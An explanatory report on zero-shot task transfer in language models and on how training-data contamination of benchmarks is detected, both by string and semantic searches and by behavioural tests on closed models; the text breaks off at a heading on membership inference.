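# Zero-shot task transfer in language models: checking that it is real and explaining it

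## What zero-shot transfer is and what it leaves unexplained

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the program adjusts its parameters (millions or billions of internal numbers) to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage includes no specific training in translation, arithmetic or summarising, but a pretrained model often gives a usable answer when someone types an instruction for one of these tasks. Researchers call this zero-shot task transfer, which means that the model does a task from an instruction or prompt alone, with no solved examples in the prompt and no training aimed at that task. If the prompt also includes a few solved examples, the setting is called few-shot.

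Zero-shot transfer requires that the prompt contain no examples of the task and that the model had no practice at the task during training. Anyone can check the first condition by reading the prompt. The second is harder to check because the training text may run to hundreds of billions of tokens, and outsiders often cannot see it. The claim that a model had no practice at a task is therefore usually an inference, and the strength of the evidence for it varies.

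### How a text predictor comes to answer questions

For a text made of tokens s₁, …, sₙ, a model of this kind computes

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

the probability of each token given everything before it, all multiplied together. A prompt is the text that stands before the place where the answer belongs. The user writes a question, and the model supplies what is likely to come next. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the name in-context learning for this way of working, in which the parameters stay as they are and the task arrives with the text. Wording matters a good deal. According to the textbook, adding a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" just before the answer can get multi-step reasoning of decent accuracy from a large model without a single example.

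A base model has had only pretraining. It continues documents, so whether it does the task depends on the kind of document the prompt resembles. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives an example. When the prompt was the opening sentence of a news article, GPT-3 often continued as if the sentence were a tweet, adding made-up replies. Including three earlier articles in the prompt corrected this.

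Developers now usually add instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks, each written as an instruction with its answer. The tuned model follows requests more readily, but zero-shot transfer becomes harder to assess because the test task may have been among the tuning tasks. Developers can avoid this problem by testing the model on a held-out task, which they keep out of a training stage for that purpose. The instruction-tuned models FLAN and T0 were tested this way.

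Researchers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with accepted answers and a rule for scoring. If the benchmark offers options, the researcher need not let the model write anything. It is enough to compute how probable each option is as a continuation of the question and to take the highest. A raw product of probabilities penalises long options, so Brown and colleagues mostly compared the probability per token. On three tests they used a different correction,

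P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:"),

which takes away the advantage of phrases that are common whatever the question. They settled on it because it raised scores on development questions from those same tests. That is a small use of the task's own labelled data, in the scoring rather than the training, and it went into results that carry the label zero-shot.

The other method is free generation, in which the model writes an answer and the researcher compares it with a reference. Exact match accepts only the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, gives partial credit for shared runs of words. Both go up to 100. Free generation is more demanding because the model has to get the form of the answer right as well as its content. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that it misunderstood the format,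 and the researcher can't tell which from the score alone.

### From unseen classes to unseen tasks

"Zero-shot" originally had a narrower meaning. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and its training data normally includes examples of every class. In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) asked how a system could handle classes it had no examples of, and ran experiments on character recognition and on a ranking problem from drug discovery. They looked forward to an agent that would be given a specification of a problem before attempting it, with very few examples or none, much as a language model is given a prompt.

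A year later, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues formalised the setting in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*. Their classifier first maps a raw input to a list of properties, then looks up the class whose listed properties are closest. For example, with five yes-or-no properties of animals (furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous, slow-moving), a dog has the code 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. If the classifier has learned to recognise fur and tails from pictures of other animals, it has a good chance of labelling a dog correctly without having been trained on a picture of one, provided that its table includes the code for "dog".

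The researchers tested this on brain scans. Nine people looked at 60 words with small drawings and thought about the objects while a scanner recorded their neural activity. The researchers trained the system on 58 of the words, then had it match the scans for the other two to their words. They repeated this for all 1,770 possible pairs. The system was right 80.9% of the time on average when the properties of each word came from people's answers to 218 questions about it, such as "can you hold it?", and 69.7% of the time when they came from word statistics. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

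This older work is useful for comparison because the researchers knew so much about what they were testing. They had removed the two test words themselves, so the classes were certainly unseen. They had built both steps of the method, so they knew why it could succeed. For an idealised version with yes-or-no properties, they also derived a guarantee for new classes. It is the product of three probabilities: that every property detector learns well enough, that the detectors' combined mistakes stay within a tolerance, and that no wrong class lies nearer than the right one. The tolerance is smaller for a class with close neighbours in the table, so one could predict which new classes would be hard.

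With large language models, "zero-shot" came to refer to unseen tasks rather than unseen classes. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) describes the aim of the newer research as a model that generalises to a wide range of target tasks without explicit training on them. These tasks count as unseen because the developers did not set out to teach them, not because anyone removed them from the training data. This is a much weaker assurance than a list of 58 words with two missing.

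Brown and colleagues were uneasy about the phrase "zero-shot transfer" because some authors had used it for prompts that contained demonstrations, on the ground that the model's parameters did not change. They therefore used "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" only to count the demonstrations in the prompt, and said explicitly that the terms leave open whether a model learns a task afresh or recognises one from training. Much of the later confusion comes from treating these descriptions of the prompt as findings about training.

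### GPT-2 and the hypothesis of natural demonstrations

The newer sense owes much to GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, which they found through links that Reddit users had rated well. They then tested it on tasks for which other groups had built dedicated systems.

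GPT-2's best result among these was on CoQA, a reading comprehension test in which a system answers a series of conversational questions about a passage. It scored 55 F1, matching or beating three of four baseline systems without the 127,000 or more training examples they had used. The best trained system was by then close to the human score of 89. The prompt consisted of the passage, the conversation so far and a cue for the answer, so for every question after the first it presumably included earlier questions with their answers, which helps somewhat with the format. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often relied on a crude rule, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

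The model did worse on the other tasks. To get summaries of news stories, the researchers appended "TL;DR:", the internet abbreviation for a short version, to each article. Averaged over the three usual measures of word overlap, the summaries scored 21.4, against 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 31.6 for its first three sentences. Without the cue, the score fell to 15.0. The drop is better evidence than the score, because it shows that a few characters of ordinary text can switch the model towards a task, even one it does badly.

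GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating from English to French and 11.5 from French to English, where the best system trained without paired texts scored 33.5. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it answered 4.1% correctly. The prompts for both tasks contained example pairs, so these are few-shot results in this report's terms, although the paper presents them as zero-shot.

Even a modest score in French was surprising, because the team had filtered out pages in other languages, and a later search found only 10 megabytes of French. They explained this by noting that web text contains natural demonstrations of tasks. For example, English pages quote French and translate it. In one passage they cite, a speaker dislikes the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. Being able to translate helps a model predict such passages, so the team speculated that a large enough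 model will begin to learn the tasks that occur in its text in order to predict that text better.

They supported the idea with an argument about training objectives. Performing one task means estimating p(output | input), while a general system must estimate p(output | input, task). Language can express the task, the input and the output, so all three can sit in one sequence, such as "translate to French", an English sentence, and its French version. Ordinary supervised training scores the model only on the last part, whereas pretraining scores it on every token. A model that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the last part as well as possible. The best solution for pretraining is therefore also a best solution for the supervised task, but training may not get close to it in practice. Preliminary experiments in a simplified set-up suggested that large models do learn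 this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

This makes the hypothesis plausible but does not show that GPT-2 learned its French from the glosses. Testing that would require removing the glosses, training the model again and checking whether it could still translate, which Radford and colleagues did not do. If the hypothesis is right, GPT-2 was trained on solved examples of translation, though they were scattered and unlabelled. It was then "never trained to translate" only in the sense that its developers did not intend to train it for that task.

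### GPT-3: larger scores and an uneven profile

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many, and its training covered 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues compared prompts with an instruction only against prompts with as many solved examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. A selection of their results:

| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational reading questions (CoQA) | 81.5 F1 | 85.0 F1 |
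| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 41.5% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| French to English | 21.2 BLEU | 39.2 BLEU |
| English to French | 25.2 BLEU | 32.6 BLEU |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| Verbal analogies from a US college entrance test | 53.7% | 65.2% |
| Adding two four-digit numbers | 4.0% | 25.5% |
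| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.4% |

On CoQA, the gap to the trained systems had shrunk to about nine points. On TriviaQA, the zero-shot score exceeded the 60.5% scored by an 11-billion-parameter model trained on TriviaQA's training set. Present systems do far better than these old models, but the table is useful for comparing its columns.

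The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores has more than one cause. On WebQuestions the examples nearly triple the score, but a few dozen of them can hardly have taught the model the facts it needed for the other questions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. LAMBADA is a clearer case. A language model cannot tell from the passage that the missing word must end the sentence, and most of GPT-2's errors there were sensible continuations that did not end it. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank form show the model this rule.

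GPT-3 could barely remove stray symbols from a word when the prompt had no examples, but with examples it succeeded two times in three. The task is artificial and unlikely to occur on the web. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" takes this as evidence that GPT-3 was learning the task from the prompt, but acknowledges that the pretraining data may have contained something similar. If that is right, few-shot success can include some learning from the prompt's examples, while a zero-shot score has to come from what the model had already learned.

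### In what sense a question is unseen

Suppose a model is given a typical school arithmetic problem: *A baker packs 48 rolls in bags of six and sells five bags. How many rolls are left?* The model correctly answers 18, and someone says that it had never seen the problem. This claim can mean several things, and a different kind of overlap with the training data would make each of them false.

Calling a question new may mean only that its exact wording was not in the training data. That claim fails if there is test-data contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions, with or without their answers. Contamination is worse when the answer is included, since the model could recite an answer such as "18" without doing any division or subtraction. Some matches are fairly harmless. For example, in the German translation test, Brown and colleagues found snippets of the test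 sentences in GPT-3's training data but no paired translations among the matches they inspected.

It may mean that the problem itself is new, however it is worded. Suppose a training page describes a florist who ties 48 tulips in bunches of six and sells five bunches. A search for the baker's sentence would miss this page, even though it poses the same arithmetic problem and could include the same answer. The page is a semantic duplicate, a training text that poses the same problem as a test question in different words or supplies what is needed to solve it. Training on semantic duplicates of test questions is called soft contamination.

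Or it may mean that the whole dataset is new to the model. Many benchmarks come with a training portion, written by the same people and with questions of the same length and difficulty as the test. A model trained on that portion may never have seen the baker question but still have solved hundreds like it, such as one about 56 eggs in boxes of seven. This is called task contamination, which means that the training data contains solved examples of the test task, even if it contains no test questions. The risk is shallow generalisation, where the model improves on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Detecting this requires checking whether the gain carries over to a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability.

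The most ambitious reading is that the type of task is new, so the model has never seen a solved word problem of any sort. Any school textbook in the training data makes this claim false, again through task contamination, though of a less direct kind. The claim can hardly ever be true for arithmetic if the model was trained on the open web. Brown and colleagues say much the same of translation, which GPT-3 must have learned during pretraining. They suggest that a model might learn from scratch only on unusual tasks, such as unscrambling letters or using invented words. Between these extremes they place recognising a familiar task in an unfamiliar format and adapting to a particular style of a general task.

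Finally, the answer format may be new. The benchmark might want a letter from A to D, or a bare number with no working. Format can vary independently of everything above. For example, GPT-3's training data contained 132 of the pronoun puzzles known as Winograd schemas, but laid out differently from the test, so only the content was familiar. The reverse happens when a developer knows that a benchmark is multiple-choice and adds multiple-choice exercises on other subjects to the training data. This is training on the test task, which means using any knowledge of the test's task or format to choose training data, without using the test questions. It need not involve bad faith, and searching the training data for the baker, the florist or the eggs would not reveal it.

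How new the test problems must be depends on what someone wants to conclude. A school that wants help with marking only needs the model to handle new word problems of a familiar type. Someone who argues that language models acquire abilities nobody taught them needs to show that a model can handle a new type of problem. Showing that the questions weren't in the training data does little to support that argument.

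### What a judge has to establish

Assessing a claim of zero-shot transfer raises three questions. Did the model transfer to a task that was "unseen" in a stated sense, or does overlap with its training data explain its success? What in the training data and the model's computation produced that success? Does it predict success elsewhere?

GPT-3's result on PIQA, a test of common sense about the physical world, shows how much the answers can differ. Its zero-shot accuracy was about 81%, above the 79.4% of the best model trained for the task. Brown and colleagues found in the training data some of the web pages that the question writers had used, and marked the score with an asterisk. They did not trace the success to particular documents or to anything inside the model. They also noticed informally that GPT-3 had special difficulty with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in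 the fridge, although its PIQA score alone would suggest the opposite.

Other results in the same record are also hard to extrapolate from. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 92% on choosing the cause or effect of an event, but only 49.4%, which is chance, on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. After seeing the scores, its developers suggested that GPT-3 is weak at comparing two pieces of text, and that a model which reads in only one direction may be at a disadvantage on such tasks. Model size was also a poor guide to performance in arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, while the full model almost always did.

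This condition is called opaque generalisation. The model's success on new tasks is assumed to be transfer, but nobody knows its cause, in the training data or in the model's computation, well enough to predict whether the model will succeed on the next task. Palatucci's classifier also generalised to new words, but its generalisation was not opaque, because its makers could explain how it worked and which words it was likely to get wrong. Opacity comes in degrees and depends on what investigators have found out, so an ability can become less opaque without any change to the model.

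## Searching the training data for the test

The most direct way to check that a question is unseen is to look for it in the training data. This requires access to the data and a rule for deciding when two texts count as the same. Developers have mostly compared strings of words, a method that needs little enough computation to run on an entire training set. Newer searches compare meanings and find far more overlap, although it is debatable whether all of it is contamination.

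### Matching strings of words

A string search program first normalises both texts, typically by putting everything in lower case and stripping out punctuation, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. It then cuts the test question into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The baker question from the previous section has 18 words and therefore six 13-grams, the first running from "a baker" to "five bags". The program looks for each of them in the training data.

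Whoever runs the search must then choose how much overlap counts as contamination. The strictest rule flags a question if it shares even one n-gram with any training document. Google used a looser rule for its PaLM model, counting a question as contaminated only if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). Short n-grams and low thresholds cause false alarms because unrelated texts share common phrases, while long n-grams and high thresholds miss altered copies.

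Before training begins, developers can delete the matching text from the training data. Alibaba did this for Qwen-2.5-Coder wherever a training text shared a 10-gram with a test. Once training has begun, developers can only set aside the flagged test questions and score the model again on the rest.

### Three audits by OpenAI

Radford and colleagues measured what percentage of each test set's 8-grams also occurred in GPT-2's training text. The average for common language-modelling tests was 3.2%. GPT-2 did moderately better on the overlapping text, but there was too little of it to change the reported results much.

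GPT-3's developers tried to remove the overlap before training. They deleted 13-grams that matched a test, along with a 200-character window around each, and discarded any document that these deletions split into more than ten pieces. They kept 13-grams found in more than ten training documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate or stock phrases. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and by the time they discovered it, retraining the model would have cost too much.

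For each benchmark, they therefore flagged every question that shared an n-gram with the training data, with n between 8 and 13 depending on the length of the questions, and compared the model's score on the unflagged questions with its score on all of them. They flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but excluding those questions hardly changed most scores.

A small change is weaker evidence than it looks. If d is the share of questions flagged, then

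full score − clean score = d × (score on flagged questions − clean score).

Suppose a search flags 5% of the questions, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 60% of the rest. The full score is then 61.5%, just 1.5 points above the clean score, although contamination may have helped a great deal on the flagged questions. If the search flags nearly every question, too few clean ones remain for a useful comparison. This happened to GPT-3's developers with three reading tests, where their search flagged over 90% of the questions. In every case they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers.

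The comparison can also mislead because flagged questions may be easier or harder than the others. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, the search flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored three points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the developers suspected that the flagged questions were easier, but they could not prove it. Running the same comparison on a small model takes little compute and makes the audit more convincing. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the developers found substantial genuine overlap, yet the score on the unflagged passages was within half a percent of the score on the full test.

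For GPT-4, OpenAI switched from matching words to matching characters. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes removing all spaces and symbols, picking three random 50-character strings from each exam question, and flagging the question if any of them occurred in the training data. The search mostly ignored answers, so a match shows only that some of the question's text was there. *SciLitLLM* (2024), which adapts language models to scientific literature, repeats some of the results. The search flagged 73% of an American history exam, 47% of a world history exam and 39% of the LSAT, a law school entrance test. Scores on the full exams differed negligibly from scores on the unflagged questions alone, but only about a quarter of the American history questions were unflagged.

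High overlap is common in other searches too. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) cites a search of C4, a large collection of web text, for the tests in the GLUE language-understanding suite. The search found verbatim copies of under 2% of some tests and over 50% of others. The report also cites FLAN's developers, who found overlap of 50% or more in 7 of 26 datasets.

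### What a string search lets through

All these rules can miss copied text that has been edited, because they look for unbroken runs of matching words. Suppose someone copies a long test passage but changes every thirteenth word. Any 13 consecutive words will include a changed one, so no 13-gram survives, even though 12 of every 13 words, or 92% of the text, are the same.

A short question is even easier to disguise. Suppose that a web page contains the baker question, with its answer, but has "6" where the test has "six". Applying four of the published rules to this page gives the following results:

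| Model | What counts as a match | Result for the baker question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | One shared 13-gram | 0 of 6 match, so clean |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | One shared 10-gram | 0 of 9 match, so clean |
| PaLM | 70% of 8-grams shared | 3 of 11 match (27%), so clean |
| GPT-4 | One of three 50-character strings | No match possible, so clean |

GPT-4's rule fails because the question has only 64 characters without spaces and symbols, and every 50-character stretch includes the word "six". GPT-3's rule would work if n were 8, the value its developers used for tests with short questions. None of the four rules would flag the florist problem from the previous section either.

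The questions an audit labels clean therefore have no near-verbatim copies in the training data, but they may have reworded ones. If the training data contains reworded versions of both flagged and clean questions, a model may score the same on the two groups even though contamination has raised both scores.

### Searching by meaning

A search for reworded problems has to compare what texts are about. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages, a fast, rough one and a slower, more careful one. It searches the training data of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes that data.

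The fast stage uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for a test question and a training text, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' magnitudes. The fraction equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The researchers embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data, which covers the stages after pretraining, and a random 1% of its pretraining data. They compared every test question with roughly 350 million pieces of text.

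Similarity alone does not show that two texts pose the same problem, because they may only share a topic. Almost no pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with between 60% and 85% of pairs above 0.8.

For the slow stage, the researchers took the 0.1% of texts most similar to each question and gave up to 100 of them from each training dataset to an LLM judge, one of Google's Gemini models. The judge decided whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the question. A stronger Gemini model then reviewed the matches that the first had accepted.

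To measure the judge's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled as the same problem. It was less reliable when the test question was a special case of the training problem, missing 16.5% of such pairs for one benchmark and 30.4% for another. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

### How much the search found in Olmo 3

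The researchers searched the training data for four benchmarks. MBPP consists of short Python exercises that a beginner could do, such as flattening a nested list. CodeForces has much harder problems from programming contests. ZebraLogic contains logic grid puzzles, and the part of MuSR they used contains murder mysteries.

In the data they searched, the researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. For MuSR, even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers read them and found no duplicates.

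Spiesberger and colleagues call their totals lower bounds because the judge misses some duplicates and checks only the top matches. Missed duplicates do lower the totals, but false alarms can raise the count of problems with *at least one* duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated texts, independently each time, it would almost certainly accept at least one of 100 candidates for a problem with no duplicates. The second review should remove many of these false alarms.

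This worry hardly matters for MBPP, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates and the closest text was a duplicate for 90% of problems. For CodeForces, the closest text was a duplicate only 28% of the time, so the 76% figure depends on checking candidates far down the list. The judge made few false acceptances on the labelled CodeForces pairs, but there were only 23 pairs of each kind. The 76% is a reasonable estimate, though less certain than the MBPP figure.

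The number of duplicates per problem is less clear. The researchers estimate from the 40% figure that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem. Elsewhere they mention tens to one hundred duplicates per problem across the whole search, a rate more than a thousand times lower. The two figures could be consistent if the smaller one counts only the pairs that the judge read.

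For ZebraLogic, the researchers found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 puzzles, with solutions, in the data for reinforcement learning, a late training stage that rewards a model for good answers. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the resulting model, and has since corrected the error. A working string filter would have caught exact copies, so presumably the filter never ran on that data or against that test. OpenAI did not check GPT-4's post-training data for exam questions because it considered the data too small to be likely to contain any particular question, a reason that is hard to accept after the ZebraLogic result.

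The filters themselves were inadequate for catching the reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the filtering procedures several developers had published and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs each procedure would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
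| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters because the Olmo team had already filtered its data, which probably removed many of the easy matches. The table shows how poorly the filters handle what remains, and the rates could be higher on raw web text. Still, a developer who runs one of these filters and finds nothing learns very little about whether the data contains reworded questions.

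### A case in a released model

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how reworded test questions got into the training data of the language model Soofi S. The second phase of pretraining included a small dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to contain paraphrased questions from the *training* portions of 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German.

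One of the sources was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that has no training portion. Its publishers release the whole test as a single file with the default label "train". The team's software chose files by label, so it included the test questions, and paraphrased and machine-translated versions of them went into training. Outsiders noticed the mistake after the release, when they read the published dataset. An audit then found the same mistake with three more benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

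The team had been tracking benchmark scores during training and had seen nothing odd. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 and did not jump when the contaminated data was introduced. Over the same period the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.0 on science and technology questions. Nobody knows how much of the GPQA gain came from the leaked questions, since measuring it would require a second training run without them.

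Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and released a corrected dataset. They will check each source against a list of genuine training portions and screen the final mixture for n-grams that overlap with their tests. The list addresses the cause of the accident, but the n-gram screen would probably have missed most of these questions, because they were paraphrases and half of the dataset was in another language.

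QA-base would matter to anyone assessing zero-shot transfer even without the accident. Paraphrased training questions are solved examples of the test task, so including them is deliberate task contamination, even if it may help train a useful model. The team points out that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 have used similar material.

### Does a more general problem count?

The results of a search depend on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues use a functional definition, in which a training problem duplicates a test problem if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. This includes training problems that are more general than the test problem. The obvious objection is that such problems are ordinary learning material. A textbook that explains how to sort a list of any length has not leaked the answer to an exam question about sorting five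 numbers, and a student who applies the method has learned what the book was meant to teach.

Taken literally, the definition could also count all successful learning as contamination. If a model learns a method from one problem and applies it to another, then learning the first was evidently enough to solve the second. The second Gemini review used an even looser standard, under which Gemini judged whether the training problem gives significant insight into a major part of the test problem, as many good lessons do.

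The pairs differ a great deal. In one CodeForces test problem, a cake is shaped like a polygon, cuts are allowed only between certain chosen corners, and the solver must find how many triangular pieces are possible. The training data contains the contest's harder version, in which the solver may also pick some extra corners. Setting the number of extra corners to zero gives the test problem, so a program that solves the harder version also solves the test problem, which makes this pair hard to see as anything but a leak.

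One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate explains how to find the stretch with the largest sum in a list of numbers. The same method works if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this is arguably what the problem tests.

In a third pair of problems, both ask how many pairs of numbers in a list satisfy a divisibility condition. The training problem accepts any positive numbers but at most 100,000 of them, whereas the test problem allows up to 500,000. CodeForces rejects programs that are too slow, so a solution to the training problem might fail the test. The researchers say they took care over such cases, but the two problem statements don't show that this pair qualifies.

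To see how much rests on disputed pairs, one can look at their classification of 2,350 duplicates. A language model assigned each pair to a single type:

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
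| Training problem more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Excluding the more general problems would remove 8% of the CodeForces pairs and 23% of the MBPP pairs, so most of the finding would stand. The last row matters more, because someone who thinks a model may fairly learn an algorithm from one problem and apply it to a different one would reject most of the CodeForces pairs. Only the first four rows are duplicates on nearly any view, and they make up 27% of the pairs for CodeForces and 30% for MBPP. These are percentages of pairs, so they cannot be used to work out how many test problems would still have a duplicate under a stricter definition.

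Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the score is meant to show. A training text that describes a method refutes the claim that the model devised it, but not the claim that the model can use it. If the text really taught the model the method, the model should also do better on related tests, and fine-tuning experiments can check whether it does.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a more radical version of the objection, that developers may want every common task in the training data because users care whether a model works, not how far it generalises. They reply that developers should then say so, since a test score normally implies that the training and test data were kept apart.

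### What a search cannot reach

The search covered only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Duplicates found in such a small random sample suggest many more in the whole, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. If the full pretraining data contained 50 separate duplicates of a MuSR mystery, a 1% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The evidence that there are no MuSR duplicates is therefore much stronger for the post-training data, which the researchers searched in full.

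Olmo 3 may also be unrepresentative. Some developers now generate large amounts of synthetic training text by rewording existing documents, which deliberately produces semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training sets to contain more of these duplicates than Olmo 3's pretraining data does, but nobody outside the companies can check.

When a developer has not released its training data, outsiders cannot run either kind of search and must rely on the developer's account. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the procedures developers disclosed for nine models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Only Google's account of Gemini 2.5 mentioned filtering by meaning, and it did not describe the method.

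## Testing for overlap when the training data is closed

An outsider who cannot search the training data has to look for signs of overlap in the model's behaviour. A model that was trained on a test may score lower on tests published later, or on a new test of the same kind. It may also recite the test's questions, give them unusually high probabilities, or give their published order a higher probability than other orders. All of these signs can have other causes, and contamination can leave no sign.

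### Comparing datasets by date

A dataset published after a developer collected a model's training data should be absent from that data. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, used this idea to test 12 models, each on 16 classification datasets, in which every answer is one of a few fixed labels. Five of the models were from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and seven were open models such as LLaMA and BLOOM. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, and newer in 56.

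Li and Flanigan counted how often a model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the dataset's most common label. In their published scores, models beat it zero-shot in 67 of the 136 pairs with an older dataset, but in only 7 of the 56 with a newer one. The difference was statistically significant both zero-shot and few-shot. They then excluded five of the newer pairs because the model could write examples of the task on request. In the remaining 51, they found only one case where a model beat the baseline by a significant margin. They concluded that task contamination probably explains much of the GPT-3 series' improvement over time.

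The newer datasets may simply have been harder. Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on it (R² = 0.001). This suggests that the newer tasks are no harder to learn from training examples. They could still be harder to do from an instruction, since several are quite specialised. One is to decide whether a statement about monetary policy is "hawkish" or "dovish", and another concerns the validity of legal wills.

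Instruction tuning might also explain why the later GPT-3 models did so well on old datasets. Li and Flanigan reject this explanation because scores rose on the older datasets and fell on the newer ones between the versions davinci-001 and davinci-002. In their tables, however, the fall is mainly in the zero-shot scores. With examples in the prompt, davinci-002 did better than davinci-001 on five of the seven newer datasets, so it may have had trouble with the instructions or the answer format rather than with the tasks.

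The models' weakness is a more serious problem. The original GPT-3 scored 0.3% zero-shot on a 2013 sentiment dataset with a majority baseline of 50.9%, evidently because it failed to answer in the required form. With examples in the prompt, it scored 91.7%. Half of the 56 newer pairs come from the four models with the oldest training data, and three of those models never beat the baseline zero-shot on a newer dataset. Excluding the five pairs also removed three of the seven zero-shot successes, all by later GPT-3 models.

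Later models do much better on new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models available up to July 2024 on newly written problems. All the models could solve some of the problems, and the strongest did about as well on them as on an older public test. But this does not show how later models would do zero-shot on an unfamiliar type of task, because school arithmetic is very familiar and the prompts included five solved examples.

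If contamination raises scores a lot, a model should do worse on newer datasets of similar difficulty, so finding no drop is fairly reassuring. A drop is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes. Release dates can also mislead, because a dataset may reach a model's developer before it is published. The creators of the monetary policy dataset tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used the data sent to its servers in those tests.

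### Getting the model to recite the test

If a model can reproduce a long and distinctive passage from a test, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. Short or predictable answers are weaker evidence because the model might have produced them without training on the test.

Li and Flanigan ran such a test with Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries. They withheld the names of the tables and columns, then counted how many of the model's queries matched the reference exactly. Models with more exact matches also scored higher on the benchmark when given the names, with a correlation of 0.88. Li and Flanigan consider this strong evidence of contamination, although they could not say how much it had raised the scores. But a better model would also guess more names correctly, because the questions hint at them. A question about how many singers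 there are, for example, suggests a table called "singer".

They also tried a looser test, asking each model for training examples of a task and accepting the examples even if they matched nothing in the dataset. Two of the later GPT-3 models, davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced examples for all nine of the datasets from before 2021. This is weak evidence of overlap, because a capable model can make up an example of a task it understands.

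We learn even less from a failed extraction. Li and Flanigan searched the small public dataset used to tune the open model Alpaca and found eight examples of the sentiment task and four of a task about metaphors in news headlines. Alpaca produced no examples of either task when asked. A base model may not follow the request, and any model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

### Membership inference

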